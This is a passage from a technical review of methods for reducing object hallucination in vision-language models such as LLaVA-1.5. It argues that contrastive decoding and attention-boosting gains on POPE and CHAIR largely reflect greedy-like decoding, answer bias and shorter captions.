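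An example from Yin and colleagues illustrates why the model answers "no" when the image is noisy. Asked how many uncut fruits a picture contained, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly answered four. As they added more noise to the picture, its answer fell to three, then two, then zero, so the noise made it overlook fruit rather than invent it. With VCD, the model still answered four.

They then built two methods that could not reduce hallucination. One added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" were close. On the COCO random split with LLaVA-1.5-7B, these methods scored 87.6% and 89.6%, compared with 88.6% for VCD and 87.1% for greedy decoding. With the 13B model, both beat VCD, scoring 90.2% and 90.0% against 89.2%.

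Their full tables make VCD look worse than their explanation does. Under greedy decoding, VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on seven of the nine subsets, and the average drop over all nine was 1.5 points. Accuracy can fall even when VCD balances the answers better. On the random split of A-OKVQA, VCD moved the share of "yes" answers from 45.1% to 52.0%, closer to the correct 50%, but accuracy fell from 88.6% to 86.8%. The rule that changed close calls to "yes" reached a similar share, 51.3%, with an accuracy of 89.0%. VCD therefore flips some answers that a simple shift would have left unchanged.

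### Less randomness

The other side effect comes from the plausibility constraint. When Yin and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-7B whether there was a cell phone in a picture without one, it gave "yes" a probability of 8.8% and "no" 91.2%, so sampling would give the wrong answer about once in eleven tries. With $\beta = 0.1$, the cut-off is a tenth of the higher probability, or 9.1%, so the constraint removes "yes" and the model always answers "no". At this $\beta$, when there are two possible answers, the constraint removes the less likely one whenever its probability is below 1/11.

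The constraint contains no information about hallucination, so Yin and colleagues tested it with sampling but without subtraction. The table gives accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO questions, with Ren and colleagues' figures for comparison.

| Method | Source | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Yin and colleagues | 83.6% | 82.4% | 80.2% |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | Yin and colleagues | 85.4% | 84.1% | 81.8% |
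| Sampling with VCD and the constraint | Yin and colleagues | 87.8% | 85.8% | 81.1% |
| Greedy decoding | Yin and colleagues | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |
| Sampling with VCD | Ren and colleagues | 87.7% | 85.4% | 80.9% |
| NoLan-Plus | Ren and colleagues | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.8% |

The two papers report similar results for VCD, so its reported gain over sampling is reproducible. However, greedy decoding achieves nearly all of that gain on the random split, matches VCD on the popular split, and beats it by 2.5 points on the adversarial split, which should be the best test of whether a method counters the language prior.

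Yin and colleagues write that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the improvement. That overstates its effect on the random split, where it accounts for 1.8 points of VCD's 4.2-point gain. The rest probably comes from the extra "yes" answers, which help on this split.

Neither side effect improves captions over greedy decoding. In Yin and colleagues' test, CHAIR-S was 21.6% for greedy decoding, 25.4% for VCD and 24.9% for SID. These scores are far lower than usual for detailed captions, so only the differences between them are informative.

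### Where the wrong "yes" forms

Bendre and colleagues asked whether the subtraction responds to hallucination at all. They ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on 9,000 COCO questions from POPE and used the logit lens to read the yes/no margin at every layer, in both the normal and the degraded run. The difference between the two margins at layer $\ell$ is the shift that contrastive decoding applies:

$$\Delta_\ell = m_\ell - m'_\ell$$

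They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict something from a hidden state. One probe could detect from layer 8 of 32 whether the object was in the picture, with an AUC of 0.958. When the object was absent, another could predict from layer 12 whether the model would wrongly answer "yes", with an AUC of 0.970. Both layers come well before the late layers whose weak attention to the image is supposed to cause the error. However, a probe can predict an error before the model's decision is final. At layer 12 it might only detect that the question is hard, for instance because the object fits the scene.

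VCD's shift appears later. For the wrong "yes" answers, it averages 0.19 over the first 12 layers, rises to 17.88 at layer 19 and falls back to 3.32 at the output. A late shift can still carry useful information, so Bendre and colleagues tested whether this one does, using the 3,453 questions that the model correctly answered "yes" and the roughly 260 that it wrongly answered "yes". A useful shift would push the wrong answers towards "no" more than the right ones, and the AUC measures how often it does so for a random pair of one wrong and one right answer.

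| | AUC | Average shift, wrong "yes" | Average shift, right "yes" | Share of wrong "yes" answers pushed further towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's AUC is indistinguishable from chance (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.55). Its shift is about as large as the model's typical margin of 3.16, but it affects right and wrong answers almost equally. ICD does push wrong answers towards "no", but too weakly to change many of them.

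The degraded runs explain much of this because they still contain information about whether the object is present. A probe can detect this information with an AUC of 0.777 for VCD and 0.940 for ICD. Subtracting a degraded run from the normal run therefore cancels much of the signal that the correction needs.

SID is a less clear case than Bendre and colleagues suggest. It raises the margin of right answers by 1.5 more than that of wrong ones, about half the typical margin, which is a real signal even though a general push towards "yes" partly hides it. Bendre and colleagues argue that whether an answer is right explains under 3% of the variation in SID's shift, but only 7% of the "yes" answers are wrong, which limits how much variation this distinction could explain.

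To check that their test could find an effect, Bendre and colleagues constructed a shift from a probe's estimate that the object was absent. This shift separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of about 0.89. The test also detected selective shift mixed into the real shifts in amounts 9 to 24 times smaller than the real shifts. The constructed shift's performance suggests that LLaVA often holds usable information about an object's absence even when it answers "yes". However, the probe reads the hidden state after the whole question, so it may partly rely on which object the question names.

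### One number for every question

In a further control, Bendre and colleagues replaced the subtraction with a single constant added to every question's margin, which can't carry information about any picture. The best constant, +0.84, gave an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, 85.04% for VCD and 85.89% for SID. They chose it on the same 9,000 questions they scored it on, but the advantage from tuning one number on that many questions should be small. They also replaced each of VCD's shifts with the average shift, which needs no tuning, and accuracy rose from 85.04% to 86.48%. The variation in VCD's shifts between questions, the only part that could carry information about the picture, therefore lowered its accuracy.

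A method can score higher on POPE without inventing fewer objects. Its accuracy and its share of "yes" answers together determine how many absent objects it reports and how many present ones it misses. The table shows the error counts calculated from these two figures, out of 4,500 questions about absent objects and 4,500 about present ones.

| | Accuracy | Invented objects affirmed | Real objects missed |
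|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 85.5% | 257 | 1,047 |
| VCD | 85.0% | about 590 | about 750 |
| ICD | 85.0% | about 220 | about 1,120 |
| SID | 85.9% | about 380 | about 890 |

Under greedy decoding, four fifths of LLaVA's errors are missed objects. VCD reduces those but more than doubles the number of invented objects that the model affirms. ICD is the only method that lowers that number, by about 40, but it misses about 75 more real objects. Like VCD, the constant of +0.84 makes the model more willing to say "yes", which raises accuracy but worsens hallucination.

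### Captions and matched noise

For captions, Bendre and colleagues tested LLaVA and two newer models on 500 COCO images with the prompt "Describe this image in detail." VCD and SID both include the plausibility constraint with $\beta = 0.1$, so comparing them with the row for the constraint alone isolates the effect of the subtraction. All figures are CHAIR-S.

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
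|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Greedy decoding has the lowest CHAIR-S for every model. Adding VCD's subtraction to the constraint raised CHAIR-S by 3.8 to 5.3 points. Adding SID's also raised it in the two newer models, where the constraint alone recovers over 90% of the difference between sampling and greedy decoding, compared with about half in LLaVA. The constraint therefore brings sampling closer to greedy decoding on yes/no questions than on captions, where many words have several plausible alternatives. On 60 questions that call for longer answers, LLaVA's sampled answers shared 34% of their distinct tokens with its greedy answers without the constraint, 41% with the constraint at $\beta =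 0.1$, and 97% at $\beta = 1$.

Bendre and colleagues then replaced the difference between the two runs with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with the same average and spread. LLaVA's CHAIR-S was 51.4% with noise matched to VCD and 57.2% with VCD itself, so VCD's subtraction did worse than random noise. With noise matched to SID it was 51.5%, compared with 51.8% for SID itself. The noise is small and the constraint still applies, so the results should be close to the 53.4% from the constraint alone. The gap between 51.4% and 53.4% is within the margin of error for 500 captions, so it doesn't show that noise reduces hallucination.

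They also checked whether the subtraction raises or lowers the logits of object words. Among the objects that LLaVA named with VCD, the subtraction had raised the logits of 66.5% of the invented ones and 61.1% of the real ones. This comparison is biased, because a word whose logit went up is more likely to end up in the caption. A fairer count covers the ten most likely candidates at each step, whether or not the model chose them. In that count, VCD raised the logits of 49.7% of the invented objects and 53.3% of the real ones, about half of each.

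Adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves their probabilities unchanged, so the direction of the change alone doesn't show whether real objects gain more than invented ones. With SID, they do in all three models, by an average of 0.70 in LLaVA, 0.34 in Qwen2.5-VL and 0.66 in InternVL3. SID's signal on the yes/no questions therefore also appears in captions, but it was not enough to beat greedy decoding.

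The layer-by-layer analysis covers only one model and one benchmark. Bendre and colleagues also do not report object recall, so greedy captions might contain fewer invented objects partly because they mention fewer objects overall.

### Later variants against greedy decoding

Ha, Baek and So (2026), in *First Logit Boosting*, supply the missing figure for real objects. They had LLaVA-1.5 describe AMBER's 1,004 images with greedy decoding and compared several methods. M3ID subtracts a run without the image, and subtracts more as the caption grows. Their own method, First Logit Boosting (FLB), subtracts nothing. It stores the logits $l_0$ from the first token of the caption, when the image has had the least competition from text, and adds a growing share of them to every later prediction:

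$$z_{\text{FLB}} = z + \gamma\,(1 - e^{-\lambda t})\,l_0$$

Here $t$ is the position in the caption, $\gamma = 0.3$ and $\lambda = 0.05$.

| Greedy decoding with | Mentioned objects that are invented | Captions with an invented object | Real objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| no change | 7.1% | 32.4% | 50.5% |
| VCD | 8.2% | 38.0% | 52.2% |
| ICD | 6.4% | 30.6% | 51.0% |
| M3ID | 7.0% | 37.5% | 55.8% |
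| FLB | 4.9% | 25.2% | 48.8% |

VCD again does worse than plain greedy decoding, though it covers slightly more real objects. ICD does slightly better than greedy decoding on all three measures. The difference is 18 captions in a single comparison, but it is the best result for a subtraction method here and fits the finding that ICD pushes wrong answers in the right direction. M3ID covers five points more of the real objects with the same share of invented objects. More of its captions contain an invented object, as expected when captions mention more objects.

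FLB has a smaller advantage over greedy decoding than over sampling. With sampling, FLB lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 48.9% to 31.6%, but greedy decoding alone reached 32.4%. FLB also works differently from the idea behind it. Ha and colleagues found that boosting only the word "The" had most of the effect, lowering the share from 48.8% to 29.9%, while boosting only nouns lowered it to 41.1%. Sentences that begin with "The" tend to return to objects the caption has already named, so the model introduces fewer new ones. On POPE, FLB scored the same as the plausibility constraint alone, because a one-word answer has no later tokens to boost.

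NoLan has no published greedy baseline. Ren and colleagues compare it with sampling, and on COCO the accuracy of its stronger version, NoLan-Plus, is within 0.3 points of the greedy results that Yin and colleagues report for the same model. NoLan-Plus varies the strength of the subtraction from token to token:

$$\alpha = 0.8\,\big(\tanh(1/\gamma) + 1\big)$$

In this formula, $\gamma$ is the average of the two Kullback–Leibler divergences between the predictions with and without the image. The subtraction is strongest, at 1.6, where the image changes the prediction least.

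NoLan does not use the constraint, but the subtraction itself can make sampling less random. In the cell-phone example, the margin in favour of "no" is 2.34. If the text-only run favours neither answer, subtracting it with $\alpha = 1$ doubles the margin to 4.68, and the probability of "yes" drops from 8.8% to 0.9%. On POPE, Ren and colleagues found that the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, fell from 0.65 to 0.38. They take this as a sign of stable predictions. It also means that sampling with NoLan resembles greedy decoding.

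The result on Qwen2.5-VL-7B shows the same problem with POPE's accuracy score. NoLan-Plus raised accuracy on the COCO random split from 83.7% to 88.6%, while precision fell from 99.2% to 92.9% and recall rose from 67.9% to 83.7%. The split has 1,500 questions about objects in the image and 1,500 about absent ones. The model finds 236 more of the real objects, but it also says that 96 absent objects are present, up from 8. That may be a good tradeoff for many uses, but it doesn't reduce object hallucination.

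Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding*, argue that handmade distortions such as noise don't resemble the errors models make. They instead train a second projector on hallucinated answers, so that the degraded run produces typical hallucinations for the given picture. In their tests, VCD lowered LLaVA-1.5's average over six benchmarks from 35.7 to 35.3, while their method, trained only on hallucinated answers, raised it to 36.6. On MMHal-Bench, a separate benchmark, their method made almost no difference, and the hallucination rate stayed at 70%. A more realistic degraded run preserves general ability better than noise does, but it isn't clear from these results that it removes many more hallucinations.

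### What the failure says about language priors

Yin and colleagues conclude that the premise of contrastive decoding is flawed, and that hallucinations often arise because models fail to connect a concept such as "uncut" to the picture. Their experiments support a narrower conclusion, that VCD's noisy images don't isolate the language prior on POPE. VCD assumes that a model given a noisy image will answer from its language prior, but on POPE it mostly answers "no" because it can't see the object. Subtracting that answer therefore tests the effect of not seeing the object. VCD could fail for this reason even if the language prior were a major cause of hallucination.

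Subtracting a cleaner estimate of the prior would also cause errors, because the prior is often right. In a kitchen, it favours both the refrigerator and the microwave, and a method that penalises both will lose some correct words. These problems with subtraction do not affect the evidence for the prior from other experiments. Without the image, LLaVA's captions still favour invented objects over real ones, and shortening the preceding text still reduces hallucinations.

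However, VCD's gains on POPE are no longer evidence for the prior, because greedy decoding and a constant produce the same gains without estimating it. The results also suggest that models can invent objects without weak attention or habit. Sampling, which sometimes draws a less likely word, was enough to put invented objects into 7.4% more of LLaVA's captions than greedy decoding did, and 8.4% more of Qwen2.5-VL's.

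A fair test of the language prior would subtract the predictions of a text-only run, use greedy decoding throughout, and count invented and real objects separately. M3ID's result on AMBER comes closest to this. Subtracting the text-only prediction left the share of invented objects at 7.0% and helped the model name more of the objects in the image, which suggests that the prior makes captions incomplete at least as much as it makes them false.

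## What the successful interventions prove about the cause

The successful interventions are only weak evidence for the last of the four claims, that raising attention to the image removes invented objects by repairing their cause. In LLaVA-1.5 they lower hallucination scores, by half in the best cases, but they could do so by compensating for a fault elsewhere or by making captions name fewer objects of every kind. Experiments on individual attention heads come closer to identifying a cause, and they point mostly to heads that attend heavily to text.

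### From a remedy to a cause

The argument that weak attention causes hallucination needs four premises:

1. The deep layers attend little to the image when the model names an invented object.
2. Raising attention to the image lowers CHAIR.
3. A lower CHAIR means that the model invents fewer objects and otherwise describes the picture as well as before.
4. If raising attention removes an error, low attention caused it.

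LLaVA-1.5's last five layers attend little to the image, even when the model correctly names a refrigerator. Raising attention to the image lowers the model's score on CHAIR, a measure of object hallucination, but raising it in layers 20 to 32 changed almost nothing. PAI, a method that raises attention to the image, had little effect on LLaVA-Next.

Premise 4 is not true in general. Suppose the text favours "microwave" over "bowl" by 1.0 logit and the image favours "bowl" by 0.7, so the model writes "microwave". Doubling the image's contribution puts "bowl" ahead by 0.4 and removes the error. But the image may also contribute 0.7 in thousands of correct captions, and this error may come from an unusually strong language prior. In that case, the boost works by offsetting the prior, even though attention to the image was not unusually weak.

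If whatever removes an error reverses its cause, other interventions would support the opposite conclusion, that models hallucinate because they get too much from the image. Che and colleagues lowered CHAIR-S by erasing image tokens, and Kim and colleagues lowered it by more than five points by overwriting a random quarter of the value vectors in some of the encoder's layers.

Let $H(a)$ be 1 if the model invents the microwave when its visual attention share is $a$, and 0 if it does not. A successful boost shows that

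$$H(a_{\text{usual}}) = 1, \qquad H(a_{\text{boosted}}) = 0$$

The claim about the cause needs a different comparison:

$$H(a_{\text{usual}}) = 1, \qquad H(a_{\text{real}}) = 0$$

Here $a_{\text{real}}$ is the share that a real object would receive at the same point in the caption. In layers 6 to 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share averages about 9% for invented objects and 12% for real ones, and most of that gap probably reflects position. A repair would therefore add three percentage points at most. PAI's useful setting multiplies the strongest image weights many times before rescaling, which probably adds well over three points.

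### Other ways to lower the score

Premise 3 fails if CHAIR falls for a reason that has nothing to do with how well the model uses the image. There are several candidates:

- Captions may get shorter. Invented objects cluster late, so a caption that stops early loses more of them than of the real ones.
- The model may become more cautious and avoid any object it is unsure of, including some that are in the picture.
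- The model may repeat itself. If a caption names three real objects and one invented one, CHAIR-I is 25%. Naming the three real ones again lowers it to 1/7, or 14%, if the count includes repeat mentions.
- The intervention may change the decoding rule. Like the plausibility constraint in contrastive decoding, it may bring sampling closer to greedy decoding, which lowers CHAIR-S by itself.
- Almost any disturbance may help a little, as the random control in Kim and colleagues' encoder experiment suggests.

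### Precision gained and recall lost

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B in *Visual Attention Never Fades*, measuring precision (1 − CHAIR-I) and object recall. They averaged the results over five random samples of 500 COCO images. OPERA penalises beam-search candidates whose attention settles on a few earlier tokens, Volcano has the model criticise and revise its own answer, and SPARC is the paper's own method.

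The last column gives the number of hallucinated objects per 100 labelled objects in the photographs. It is calculated from CHAIR-I and recall, assuming that both count each object once.

| Method | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | Object recall | F1 | Inventions per 100 real objects in the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 54.0% | 15.3% | 79.5% | 82.0 | 14.4 |
| OPERA | 55.7% | 15.5% | 78.8% | 81.6 | 14.4 |
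| VCD | 57.9% | 16.8% | 77.5% | 80.3 | 15.6 |
| Volcano | 46.2% | 12.5% | 77.8% | 82.4 | 11.1 |
| PAI | 34.9% | 9.4% | 72.4% | 80.5 | 7.5 |
| SPARC | 51.5% | 12.3% | 80.0% | 83.7 | 11.2 |

PAI has by far the lowest CHAIR scores. For every 100 objects in the images, it removed about seven hallucinated objects but also lost about seven real ones, so its F1 fell below the unmodified model's. Volcano removed about three hallucinated objects and lost fewer than two real ones.

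Jung and colleagues traced PAI's lost recall to attention that stays on the same parts of the image. They recorded attention to the image at layer 20 for the first 100 tokens of 3,000 captions and measured how much it changed from token to token. With PAI's boost, it barely changed throughout the caption. The boost adds most to patches that already have high scores, and in long captions these include image sinks. They also had a language model rate how similar the sentences within each caption were, and the boost made them more similar, so repetition is part of PAI's effect.

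SPARC avoids this by boosting only patches whose attention has just risen. At each step it compares a patch's attention $a_j$ at layer 20 with a running average $\tilde{a}_j$ of its recent attention:

$$r_j = \frac{a_j - \tilde{a}_j}{\tilde{a}_j}$$

For LLaVA-1.5, SPARC selects the patch if $r_j$ is above 1.5, meaning its attention is more than 2.5 times the average. It then multiplies the patch's value vectors by 1.1 in every layer for the rest of the caption. A patch selected ten times ends up with 2.6 times its original influence.

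This is the strongest support in the table for the idea that image content needs more weight, because recall rose slightly while hallucinations fell by a fifth. But the effect on CHAIR-S is small, at 2.4 points. On LLaVA-Next, the same method raised recall but barely changed precision, so the extra visual influence helped the model name more of what was in the picture without making hallucinations much rarer. SPARC also changes every layer, so its results can't show that the late layers were the cause.

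DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) argues from these results that both precision and recall on CHAIR can be manipulated by changing caption length. Jung and colleagues' numbers show the trade-off, but they don't separate the effect of length from the effects of caution or repetition.

### A fix for 32 heads that halves caption length

Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, measured caption length as well. They worked with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and chose 32 of them in two steps:

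1. Rank the heads by how much less attention each gives the image around invented object words than around real ones, in captions of 200 COCO images.
2. Switch off candidate heads one at a time, including some that ranked low, and keep the 32 with the largest effect on the log-probability of the invented words.

They made two changes to the model based on these heads. One is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. They trained it to prefer people's COCO captions to the model's own hallucinated ones, and because people's captions are short, the training also teaches the model to write less. The other change is a penalty during generation. When the 32 heads together give the image a share $g_t$ of less than 8% of their attention, it lowers the logit $\ell_v$ of every COCO object word:

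$$\ell_v \leftarrow \ell_v + 10\,\min(0,\; g_t - 0.08)$$

If the heads ignore the image completely, the logit of each object word drops by 0.8, which cuts the word's odds against other words by more than half. The penalty is the same for "refrigerator" and "microwave", so it makes the model less likely to name objects in general and does not raise attention to the image.

On 400 new images, the two changes together lowered CHAIR-S from 37.0% to 23.0% and CHAIR-I from 15.6% to 9.6%. The average caption shrank from 61.1 words to 29.6, and object recall fell from 0.78 to 0.70. The adapter caused nearly all of the shortening. With the penalty alone, captions averaged 62.1 words and CHAIR-S fell to 31.0%, but the effect on CHAIR-I was not statistically significant.

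This is a drop from 78 real and 14 invented objects per 100 to 70 real and 7 invented, converted in the same way as Jung and colleagues' figures. PAI ended at 72 real and 7.5 invented. PAI multiplies attention to the image, while the other method trains a few heads towards short captions, yet their results are almost identical, though on different samples of images. It is therefore hard to tell from a CHAIR score which mechanism lowered it.

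Sandhu and colleagues reran everything with limits of 64, 80 and 128 new tokens to check whether length explained the gain. Their comparison includes SPIN, which suppresses the heads that attend least to the image at each step. Each cell gives CHAIR-S followed by the average number of words.

| Token limit | Unmodified model | Adapter and penalty | SPIN | VCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.0% / 49.5 | 21.5% / 27.9 | 30.3% / 48.8 | 29.0% / 48.8 |
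| 80 | 36.5% / 60.8 | 23.0% / 29.6 | 36.8% / 58.4 | 38.5% / 60.4 |
| 128 | 51.3% / 84.2 | 21.5% / 43.7 | 47.5% / 78.2 | 51.0% / 84.0 |

The relative reduction grows from 23% at the shortest limit to 58% at the longest. Sandhu and colleagues conclude that cutting captions off can't be the only cause of the gain, and suggest that the unmodified model drifts away from the image as its captions get longer.

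There is reason for caution about all such comparisons, however, because lowering the limit from 128 tokens to 64 cut the unmodified model's CHAIR-S by 23 points, about as much as PAI did in its original test.

Setting the same token limit also doesn't make the captions equally long, since the modified model still wrote 44% fewer words at 64 tokens. The captions are closest in length when the modified model has a limit of 128 tokens (43.7 words) and the unmodified one has a limit of 64 (49.5 words). The gap in CHAIR-S is then 6.5 points, compared with 30 points when both have 128 tokens. This comparison isn't fair either, because it sets complete captions against the openings of longer ones, and models name the most obvious objects first. Sandhu and colleagues themselves call a fully length-matched evaluation, with people judging the captions, the most important missing control.

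Sandhu and colleagues ran a control that most studies lack. On 200 other images, they trained an identical adapter on randomly chosen heads, the same number in each layer. Its CHAIR-S was 40.0%, no better than the unmodified model's, while the adapter on the selected heads reached 10.0%. Both adapters were trained on the same short captions, so the choice of heads clearly matters. But the selected heads could control caption length or how readily the model names objects, and Sandhu and colleagues accept that the experiment doesn't establish better use of the image.

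### How researchers test single heads

An attention boost changes hundreds of heads at once. Head-level studies estimate what each one contributes to a word $w$ by switching it off, which means replacing its output with zeros or an average value, and running the model again:

$$\Delta_h(w) = \log p(w) - \log p(w \mid \text{head } h \text{ off})$$

A positive $\Delta_h$ means that the head supports the word. A hallucination head should support invented words more than real ones. In a hypothetical caption with an invented microwave and a real refrigerator, a head that contributes 0.40 to "microwave" and 0.38 to "refrigerator" promotes object words in general, and removing it would only make captions poorer. A head that contributes 0.40 to "microwave" and 0.05 to "refrigerator" is a candidate hallucination head. Researchers can then multiply its output by a factor below 1, or edit only its attention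 to text or to the image.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) edited one module at a time and found that attention modules contribute more to the probability of invented words than feed-forward networks do. The heads responsible were concentrated in the middle and deeper layers and strongly favoured text tokens. Their method, AD-HH, cuts the text attention of these heads. The single-module edits are stronger evidence about the cause than a global boost to image attention, because removing a component directly lowers the probability of the error.

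It does not show why the head supports the wrong word. As in the work of Cheng and colleagues, a strong contribution from text positions can come from either a language habit or misread image content stored at those positions.

Other studies suggest that no single route is responsible. *Intervene-All-Paths* (2025) scores heads separately for their effect on text-to-text and image-to-text connections, using images and questions that don't appear in the later tests. It then scales down heads chosen from the text-to-text ranking alone and scales up heads chosen from both rankings. It also reports that models rely on different routes depending on the question and answer format, which would help explain why a boost that works on captions does little for POPE.

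In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhong and colleagues tested five models of different designs with activation patching, which copies internal states from one run into another. They identified one set of components that supports correct answers and another that drives errors. Weakening the second set cut object hallucination by up to 76% with little loss of accuracy. It also reduced errors about relations between objects, but not errors about attributes such as colour. A general shortage of attention to the image would presumably affect all three kinds of error.

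### Owl and the missing arrow for length

Owl is the most explicit attempt to treat attention as a cause. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, draw a causal graph in which the image and the text each affect the caption through their own attention. Unobserved priors also affect attention, so the graph allows for a model that attends badly for reasons unrelated to the picture. To measure the balance at layer $\ell$, they divide the average weight on an image token by the average weight on a text token:

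$$\text{VTACR}^{(\ell)} = \frac{\nu^{(\ell)}}{\tau^{(\ell)}}$$

If 576 image tokens share 15% of the attention and 40 text tokens share 20%, each image token gets 0.026% on average and each text token gets 0.5%, a ratio of about 0.05. Evenly spread attention always gives a ratio of 1, however long the caption is, so the ratio removes some of the effect that token counts have on the visual attention share. In LLaVA-1.5, invented words tend to have lower ratios than real ones. Yu and colleagues do not say whether this holds when real and invented words are at the same position.

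They also changed the attention directly. Raising attention to the image reduced hallucination and shortened the output. Raising attention to the text lengthened the output and made hallucination worse. They score such a change by its total causal effect, averaging over test images

$$\Psi = 2 \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\,H(Y) > H(Y')\,\big] - 1$$

where $H(Y)$ and $H(Y')$ are the hallucination scores before and after the change. Each image counts as +1 if the score improved and −1 otherwise, so the measure ignores how large the improvement was and treats an unchanged caption as a failure.

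The graph has no arrow from attention to caption length or from length to hallucination, although length changed in the paper's experiment. The total effect therefore includes any effect of shorter captions. Separating out that effect would require holding length fixed while changing attention.

Owl's decoding method changes three things at once. In one run it raises attention to the image and lowers attention to the text, in another it does the reverse, and then it subtracts the second prediction from the first. Yu and colleagues report a 22.9% improvement on CHAIR, which can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

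### Fox and the case against attention intensity

Several members of the same team reached a different view a few months later. In *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reject the "attention intensity assumption" that hallucination comes from too little overall attention to the image. They averaged the visual attention share over all layers and heads for 1,000 faithful and 1,000 hallucinated samples from LLaVA-1.5. The two distributions largely overlapped, with no statistically significant drop for hallucinated output.

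This is compatible with the lower attention that Jiang and colleagues found in layers 6 to 19. A gap of 3.2 points in 14 of 32 layers averages to 1.4 points over the whole network, which a plot of two wide distributions could easily hide. But the result counts against the broader explanation that attention to the image is weak throughout the model.

Yu and colleagues blame particular heads that attend to the system prompt while their attention to the image is scattered. Their risk score for a head is

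$$S = m_{\text{sys}} \cdot H_{\text{vis}}$$

where $m_{\text{sys}}$ is the share of attention on everything before the image and $H_{\text{vis}}$ is the entropy of its attention within the image, which is high when the head spreads its attention over many patches. Summed over the 32 most telling heads, the score separated hallucinated from faithful samples with an AUC of 0.818. That figure is probably optimistic, because they chose and weighted the heads on the same samples.

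They interpret attention to the system prompt as a sign that the model is using language priors as a shortcut. But that span includes the start-of-text token, which is the usual attention sink. A head with most of its weight there may be passing on almost nothing, so a high $m_{\text{sys}}$ could equally indicate a head that contributes little or one that is biased toward language priors. A system prompt that tells the model to be a helpful assistant also doesn't mention the objects the model hallucinates, such as microwaves.

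Their method, Fox, scores the heads in layers 2 to 13 at each step and intervenes on the riskiest 45% in each layer, or 180 of LLaVA's 1,024 heads. It subtracts the same large constant from all of a head's attention scores. In exact arithmetic this would not change the attention weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The subtraction has an effect only because of rounding. With 16-bit numbers and a constant of 10,000, for example, neighbouring representable values are 8 apart, so scores of −2, 0 and 2 all become the same number and receive equal weight. In Yu and colleagues' examples, attention moves from the system prompt to image and text tokens. So Fox may also raise attention to the image in these heads, and its success doesn't rule out that this increase is what helps.

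Fox then adds the edited run's logits to the normal run's, weighting the edited logits by 2 when the two runs agree closely. In that case the sum is roughly three times the original logits, which is equivalent to sampling at a third of the usual temperature. A wrong "yes" with a probability of 8.8% would drop to about 0.1% even if the edit to the heads did nothing.

This makes the greedy comparison the one to trust, since multiplying all the logits by three doesn't change which word ranks highest.

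| LLaVA-1.5 captions | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.6% | 17.2% |
| Sampling with Fox | 46.4% | 12.9% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.9% | 15.4% |
| Greedy decoding with Fox | 42.6% | 12.2% |

Greedy decoding alone achieves 6.7 of the 11.2 points that Fox gains over sampling. Fox's 8.3-point gain over greedy decoding is better evidence that the edit matters. The CHAIR tables report neither caption length nor object recall. GPT-4V's rating for detail rose from 5.82 to 6.19 on 50 images, which is some evidence that the gains don't come only from captions that say less.

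### Where the heads are and what they attend to

The studies agree more about what these heads attend to than about where they are.

| Study | Location in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Attention pattern |
|---|---|---|
| AD-HH | middle and deeper layers | strongly favours text |
| AIR (Sun and colleagues) | 20 heads, densest in the middle layers | 5.1 times as much on text as on the image |
| Sandhu and colleagues | 32 heads spread over 19 layers | less on the image around invented words |
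| Fox | 180 heads per step, in layers 2 to 13 | system prompt, with scattered attention to the image |

Part of the agreement comes from how the researchers chose the heads. Sandhu and colleagues began with heads whose attention to the image drops around invented words, and Fox's score requires attention to the system prompt. Because invented words come late in a response, ranking heads by attention can also pick out heads that simply track position. The heads in AD-HH and AIR are more informative because the researchers identified them by removing heads and only afterwards found that they attend more to text.

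Tang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*, also suppress heads that focus too much on the system prompt and neighbouring text. Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs*, identify "inert" image tokens that draw a disproportionate share of attention, and exclude them when looking for the heads that matter. Otherwise, a head can appear to attend to the image when most of its attention goes to inert tokens.

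Fox also reports that, in LLaVA, the entropy of attention to the image distinguished hallucinated from faithful samples best in the deeper layers, but intervening there helped little. Intervening in layers 2 to 13 worked better. The best layers for intervention were 4 to 10 in InstructBLIP and 3 to 10 in Shikra. We would expect these results if the error forms early and the late layers only show its effects.

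### A test that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would have to separate the effect of late attention from length, caution, sampling and general disturbance. It could run on any open model:

1. Write captions with the unmodified model and greedy decoding, and label every object as real or invented.
2. Keep those captions fixed, word for word, and record the log-probability of each object word with and without a boost to image attention. The two versions then have the same length by construction.
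3. Apply the boost to one range of layers at a time, for instance 1–5, 6–19, 20–27 and 28–32, and move the same amount of attention in each.
4. Repeat this with a placebo that moves the same amount of attention to randomly chosen image tokens, and with another that moves it to random text tokens.
5. Compare real and invented objects at the same position, counting first mentions only.
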